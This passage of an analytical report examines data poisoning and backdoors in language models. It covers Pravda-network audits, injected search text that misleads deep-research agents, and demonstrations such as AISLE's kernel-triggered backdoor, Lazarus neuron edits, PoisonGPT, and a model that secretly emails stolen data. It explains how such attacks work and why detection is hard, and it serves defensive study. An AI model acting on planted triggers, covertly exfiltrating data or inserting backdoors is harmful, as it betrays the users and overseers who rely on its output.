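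CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so the behaviour can't come from a search result, a hidden instruction from DeepSeek or a filter in DeepSeek's app. It must come from training, but that doesn't mean anyone planted it. CrowdStrike writes that it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain groups with negative traits in general. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

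A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often had even stronger biases. An outsider who tested only that model might suspect that someone had poisoned its training data with a political trigger. The data did in a sense carry the behaviour, but apparently by accident.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

There is much better evidence that the Pravda network was meant to influence AI training than that it has done so. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish claims from Russian state media and friendly influencers in dozens of languages. Few people read them; one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts the network's 2025 output at 6.3 million articles. Researchers suspect that the articles are really aimed at AI systems, a tactic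 they call "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the suspicion of poisoned training data widely known. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false claims from the network and tested each on ten chatbots with three prompts. One prompt asked neutrally about the claim, another assumed it was true, and the third was written as if by someone openly trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of 450 replies, refuted it in 48.2% and gave no useful answer in the rest. Six of the ten gave reasons when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he had not banned it.

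A third of the replies were to prompts from would-be propagandists, so the total doesn't show how often ordinary users would get a false answer. NewsGuard also counted a reply as misinformation if it repeated the claim and added only a warning to be cautious.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring scheme and ran their own test in April 2025. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four replies used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

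All 34 citations came from narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none from the three prompts about claims that major news outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the problem to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. In their view, successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all types of question.

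The sample of 416 is effectively smaller, because it consists of 13 prompts asked 32 times each. Lawfare has argued that data voids and grooming can also work together. If propagandists publish the only articles on an obscure subject, a chatbot that searches for it will find little else. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, which doesn't look like an effort to target gaps, though they accept that they can't rule one out. Riddle describes an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which also found that propaganda gets into answers where reliable information is scarce, and that the topic mattered far more than the language of the prompt.

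The newest results fall between those two. In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues asked the free version of Claude about ten recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods. It repeated them in 3 of 20 replies to neutral or leading prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven audits over the previous year, Claude had cited such media in 4% of replies to similar prompts. NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase, but if the true rate were still 4%, about one in 23 20-reply audits would produce three or more such replies by chance.

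NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a broader test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July. They asked six chatbots 30 neutral or leading questions about falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots refuted the falsehood in about three-quarters of cases.

Unlike the earlier audits, this one compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR found that the relevant links on the first page of results offered only false information more often than chatbots failed to challenge the claim at all. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. In most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, as one would expect if the chatbots were passing on search results.

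### Search results or training data

Other evidence also points to web search as the source. In NewsGuard's 2025 test, 56 replies linked to Pravda articles, so the chatbots had found those articles while answering. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing Pravda posts on VK, a Russian social network. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the wider spread of falsehoods to changes companies had made since August 2024, which let chatbots search the web and made them refuse fewer questions.

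The two latest tests can reveal almost nothing about training data because they used claims that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of the models to have learned them in training. A chatbot that repeats such a claim most likely retrieved it while answering.

Propaganda may still be reaching the training data by other routes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and many developers train on Wikipedia. A *Nature* study, which NPR also describes, found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers link this to state control of Chinese-language media and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. Asking the same question in two languages is a useful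 control, but this kind of effect can arise without deliberate poisoning. Governments that control their media produce a lot of favourable text for their own citizens, and models learn from it.

Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues compared the same chatbots with search on and off. Their counts of Pravda links are therefore a poor test of grooming through training data, because a model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without a link.

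Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, show how strongly retrieved text alone can shape an answer. Deep-research agents run many searches on a question and combine the results into a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three of these agents and found that pages written by the public, especially Reddit threads, kept coming up for differently worded questions. They then placed a program between the agent and the search engine. Whenever a chosen page came up, the program added about 13 words promoting a fictional business to the search result, leaving the live web unchanged.

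| System | Runs in which the agent received the added text | Reports naming the fictional business | Share of runs with the added text that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The business never appeared when the agent had not received the added text, so the search result must have caused every recommendation. A user who asked several versions of a question and kept getting the same fictional restaurant might still reasonably suspect the model's training. In a further test with 460 questions about medical supplements, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports.

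Looking for strange text would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors based on how predictable the text is, including the perplexity measure behind ONION, and none had a ROC-AUC above 0.68. The added text was slightly more predictable than genuine posts, so a filter for odd wording would tend to delete genuine posts instead. The altered reports also closely resembled clean reports on the same question. However, Zhang and colleagues compared this similarity with the similarity between clean reports on different questions within a topic, which is naturally lower. It would have been fairer to compare it with the similarity between clean reports on the same question.

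For a user, the most practical difference between a retrieved falsehood and one learned in training is that the model may have no source to cite for the second. Every time Co-STORM received the altered page, it cited that page, and a reader who opened it could see that the recommendation rested on one anonymous comment. The other two systems cited the page 60% to 73% of the time when they received it.

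The team could not run the experiment on OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because those companies control the searches and the only alternative was to publish false text on the live web. The team could only count the agents' citations. About 12% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited were pages written by the public, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

### Telling the causes apart from outside

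An outside tester can rule out some causes by changing one condition at a time.

| Test | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Switch web search off | If the falsehood disappears, it probably came from a search result | Some services do not allow it |
| Run the published weights | Removes the provider's hidden instructions and filters | Impossible with closed models |
| Replace the suspected trigger with similar words | Whether that word matters | Does not explain why the model reacts to it |
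| Ask several companies' models | Whether the problem is specific to one developer | Developers train on many of the same websites |
| Compare versions of a model by date | When the behaviour began | Companies often change several things at once |

Testers need to choose control words carefully, because a wording can change a model's behaviour sharply without being a planted trigger, as the false discoveries in the Jane Street contest showed. A tester who suspects that "Tibet" is a trigger should also try the names of other regions, including some that are just as rare in programming requests but have no political significance. If all of them raise the error rate, the cause is probably the unusual wording.

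Tests with several models are easy to misread. If three companies' models give the same scam address, an attacker could still have planted it on websites that all three companies collected. A result found in only one model doesn't prove an attack either. For example, CrowdStrike's explanation for its DeepSeek-R1 result involves DeepSeek's own training choices.

A better test of grooming, which none of the Pravda audits ran, would combine several of these controls. The tester would choose false claims that the Pravda network published heavily in, say, 2024, and equally obscure false claims that it never published. With search off, the tester would ask versions of a model trained before and after that year about both sets. If the later version repeated the network's claims more often than the earlier one did, but not the other claims, its training data would be the likely cause. The result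 still would not show that the network was the source, because its sites copy claims that Russian state media have already published.

Side effects of training are even harder to isolate. To test CrowdStrike's explanation, someone would have to train one model with the political material and another without it, then compare the code they write. Outside testers of a commercial model can't do this because they don't control its training.

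Testing a model's answers cannot show whether the author of a false page meant to corrupt a model, meant to cheat a human reader or made a mistake. To judge intent, investigators need other evidence, such as who registered a group of websites, when their pages appeared and whether the same people posted the same false instructions on several platforms.

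## Recorded cases and how the poisoning came to light

In most published cases of poisoning, the person who planted the material later announced it, so nobody had to work out the intent from a model's answers. In the few exceptions, something went visibly wrong for real users, but the cause is often less certain than the harm.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it was supposed to learn to talk like a young American from the people who wrote to it. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch. On 25 March, Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that he did not describe.

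Twitter users could detect Tay's poisoning from its behaviour alone. Anyone could see that its posts were offensive and scroll up to the messages that had provoked them, which showed much of the cause.

It is less clear how much of this was data poisoning. Tay would repeat whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me", and those posts are not evidence of what the model had learned. In its apology, Microsoft did not separate them from posts that came from learning.

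The same kind of attack on a current assistant would be harder to see. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that some developers improve their models using conversations and feedback from users, so an attacker could manipulate the feedback and shift a model's behaviour gradually without getting into the company's systems. Because those conversations are private, a user who noticed the model getting worse could not read them to find out who had caused the change.

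### The emptied wallet

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for help with a program to trade on the Solana network. ChatGPT's code sent the private key of the trader's wallet to a fraudulent service. The wallet was emptied of about $2,500 roughly half an hour after the trader used the code.

The trader looked for the cause in the code only after noticing the theft. Until then, the model had behaved like a helpful assistant. An experienced programmer might have questioned the line that sent the wallet's private key, because anyone with that key can spend the wallet's contents and no honest trading service needs it. Recognising the problem requires some knowledge of cryptocurrency but none of data poisoning.

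Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks cryptocurrency fraud, found that an account linked to the service had spent months publishing code on GitHub that used the service's address. Outside evidence like this can suggest intent, though the code could also have been bait for human programmers. It is unclear how the address reached ChatGPT, which could already search the web by then. A few months is a short time for new pages to get into a finished model, so web search is at least as likely a route as training. The audit by Chen and colleagues, which ran without web search, makes the training route plausible in general but can't settle this case.

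### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania in early 2024 to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. The condition supposedly caused sore eyes and darkened eyelids in people who spent too long at a screen. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

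The papers contained many clues for a human reader. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The condition's name was another clue, since doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it. Some of the chatbots' replies were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing only the symptoms. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the likelier conditions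 and mentioned long hours at a screen. Many users with sore eyes would have stopped before then, and those who continued would still have been looking for an explanation.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages on which many developers train their models. The dates make this unlikely for the earliest replies, which came in April 2024. The first blog post appeared on 16 March and the first preprint on 26 April, so a developer would have had less than seven weeks to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it. The April replies probably came from web search, since Copilot and Gemini could both search the web, and a search for a word that exists on only a handful of pages will return those pages.

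Later replies are harder to explain, because newer models could have trained on the pages as well. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet, and neither magazine describes a comparison with search switched off. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* criticises chatbots for deciding inconsistently when to search, so a user can't assume that a chatbot looked something up. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature* ran a news story about the experiment in April 2026, but they could have found the story through search or received an update from their developers.

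Researchers can remove this doubt when they know what the training data contained. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers added 130 entries of invented facts to the training data, then released the datasets and intermediate versions of the models. If a Gaperon model running without a search tool repeats one of those inventions, a researcher can trace it to the training data. Alber and colleagues had the same advantage in their experiment with medical misinformation because they trained the models themselves.

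The false disease circulated for about two years before the press reported its inventor's account. Meanwhile, other researchers cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed journal, which has since retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the condition look more credible to chatbots. The chatbots' replies gave a patient little reason for suspicion, but anyone who opened the preprints would have seen within minutes that they were a joke.

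### Demonstrations with poisoned training

Researchers have also poisoned models themselves and published what they did. The cause is known for certain in these cases, but most of the models never had an unsuspecting user, so what such a user would have seen is hypothetical.

In July 2026, the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear spent about an hour and less than $100 making an open-weight model write dangerous code. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, reports that Paxton-Fear first trained the model to use a different coding style, which it kept even when told directly to switch back, and then used ten training examples to teach it a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The model regularly reproduced the flaw, including in new kinds of request and unfamiliar subjects. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

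In *SilentCall*, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples. Ten were enough for Paxton-Fear's model, probably because it had less to learn. Antipov describes no trigger, and a model that writes the same flaw everywhere doesn't have to learn when to write it. However, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report on the experiment, says that hidden behaviours of this kind activate only under specific conditions.

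If the flaw appears regularly, a company that runs a security scanner over a few dozen programs the model wrote should find it repeatedly. The same scan could find nothing if the flaw appears only under a particular condition.

Antipov also describes an earlier model by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin. While helping with drug development, the model stole data by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. A pharmaceutical researcher would have triggered the theft by doing their job. The conversation would have looked normal, but the email tool's log would have contained a message nobody asked for.

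In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model repaired security flaws correctly in both kernel code and code from ordinary projects, but in kernel code it also added one line that wrote "Hacked" to the system's log. It identified kernel code by its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. The training included contrasting examples from other projects in the same programming language and from other operating systems' kernels to keep the trigger narrow.

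A company could therefore test this model on its own software for months and see only good repairs. A kernel developer who read every changed line would have a fair chance of catching it on first use. AISLE's model placed the extra line inside the function, where it was less conspicuous than at the top, but the word "Hacked" would still stand out. A real attacker would choose a line that looked like part of the repair.

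Microsoft's work on coding agents deals with the same danger earlier in the supply chain. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. A company that fine-tunes its own agent on a poisoned dataset can look for the problem by comparing the commands the agent issues with those the original model issues on the same tasks. If the company instead downloads a checkpoint that was already poisoned, it can make that comparison only by finding a trustworthy original.

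An attacker might also corrupt the tests that developers use to improve an agent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes agents that modify themselves to score better on benchmarks. After working through a poisoned benchmark, the best-scoring agent put a backdoor in 12 of 30 programs that it wrote for new tasks. Those programs handled data correctly but contained a hidden way to send it elsewhere. At that rate, a user who carefully read five programs would have a 92% chance of encountering at least one backdoor. Ordinary tests that checked only whether the programs did their job could pass every time. The attack was unreliable, and some combinations of agent and model produced no instruction to write a backdoor in the four generations tested.

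A buyer may mistake a poisoned model for an improved one. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) shows that a model fine-tuned on a limited dataset can seem better while carrying a significant bias. The paper's definition of poisoning includes unintentionally biased data, so finding the bias would not show that anyone had attacked the model.

### Demonstrations with edited weights

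An attacker who can change a model's file doesn't need to poison any data. Reports often group this kind of tampering with data poisoning because the victim is in a similar position, but the attacker has more control and the changes leave different traces.

PoisonGPT, from 2023, is the best-known example. The French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. On a benchmark of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only about 0.1 percentage points.

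Almost anyone who asked PoisonGPT about the first Moon landing would have recognised the error at once. But a user with no reason to ask about it would have found an ordinary model. If Mithril had chosen an obscure fact, even people who asked about it might have believed the answer. The misspelt name was easier to find than the false fact, and users could spot it without querying the model, but it was Mithril itself that revealed the edit.

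*AI Integrity* recommends checksums against attackers who swap a legitimate model for a poisoned one. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. It would have helped with PoisonGPT only if the user had compared the file's checksum with that of EleutherAI's model. Comparing it with a checksum from the misspelt account could have confirmed only that the poisoned model had downloaded intact.

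Microsoft's Lazarus method, published in November 2026, adds a trigger. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the researchers reset rarely active neurons (small computing units inside the model) to respond to a trigger. Each one then forces a single token of the attacker's command into the output. In an 8-billion-parameter model, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer was enough.

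In the demonstration, an agent with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run a script from elsewhere. The script printed a banner announcing the demonstration. Without the banner, a user watching the terminal might have mistaken the download for another repair attempt. The user would also have encountered this trigger by accident, since connection errors are common when repairing servers.

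When a short harmless command replaced the script, the edited 8-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions containing the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions checked. When the model generated text freely, it produced the command about 99% of the time with the trigger. The Hacker News reports one setup in which 0.14% of trigger-free sessions produced the command. At that rate, a tester who logged every command would need about 2,100 trigger-free sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Two larger models were less consistent, with success rates between 51% and 99.5%.

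Benchmarks would have given a weak warning at best. The pass rate of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the larger models, fell from 46.59% to 42.05% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. Those rates match 41 and 37 successes out of 88 tasks. If each version was tested only once, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance, and a company without the original model's score would have nothing to compare.

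The weights are more revealing. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual edits by inspecting a model's file. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. However, fine-tuning on poisoned data may also change weights broadly, so a search for a few large changes could easily miss a backdoor learned that way.

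### Why these cases give no detection rate

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of an outsider secretly planting a trigger in a commercial model's training data. Microsoft also says it has seen no attacker use Lazarus. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would be hard to notice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions".

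Recorded cases can't show how often users detect poisoned models, because they leave out the models nobody exposed. Suppose users exposed three poisoned models last year. That would be 30% of them if companies had deployed ten, but 0.3% if companies had deployed a thousand. The public would know of the same three cases either way, and studying them more closely would not reveal the rate.

The known cases are also unusual. Tay became a scandal because its behaviour was public and offensive, and the cryptocurrency trader investigated because money had disappeared. A slanted recommendation or a slightly weaker encryption setting gives users no such obvious sign. Most of the other cases became public because their makers described them, and the payload was often designed to be recognised, such as a banner or an absurd claim about the Moon. The makers also decided when to reveal them, so the time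 they stayed hidden doesn't measure how long users would take to notice.

Misclassification can make the number of recorded poisoning cases too low or too high. A programmer who finds a planted flaw may report it as an ordinary bug or simply fix it, and a patient who catches a planted falsehood may assume the model made it up. Conversely, people cite bixonimania as an example of corrupted training data, although models probably first repeated it from search results.

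To measure a detection rate, researchers would have to give a known number of poisoned models, along with clean ones, to people who don't expect poisoning, and count who reports a problem. Oh and colleagues came closest by studying 20 developers who used a poisoned coding assistant, but they had no comparison group using a clean version. The bixonimania case involved real users and known planting dates, but only one planted falsehood, and nobody outside the chatbot companies could count how many people had received it and not reported it.
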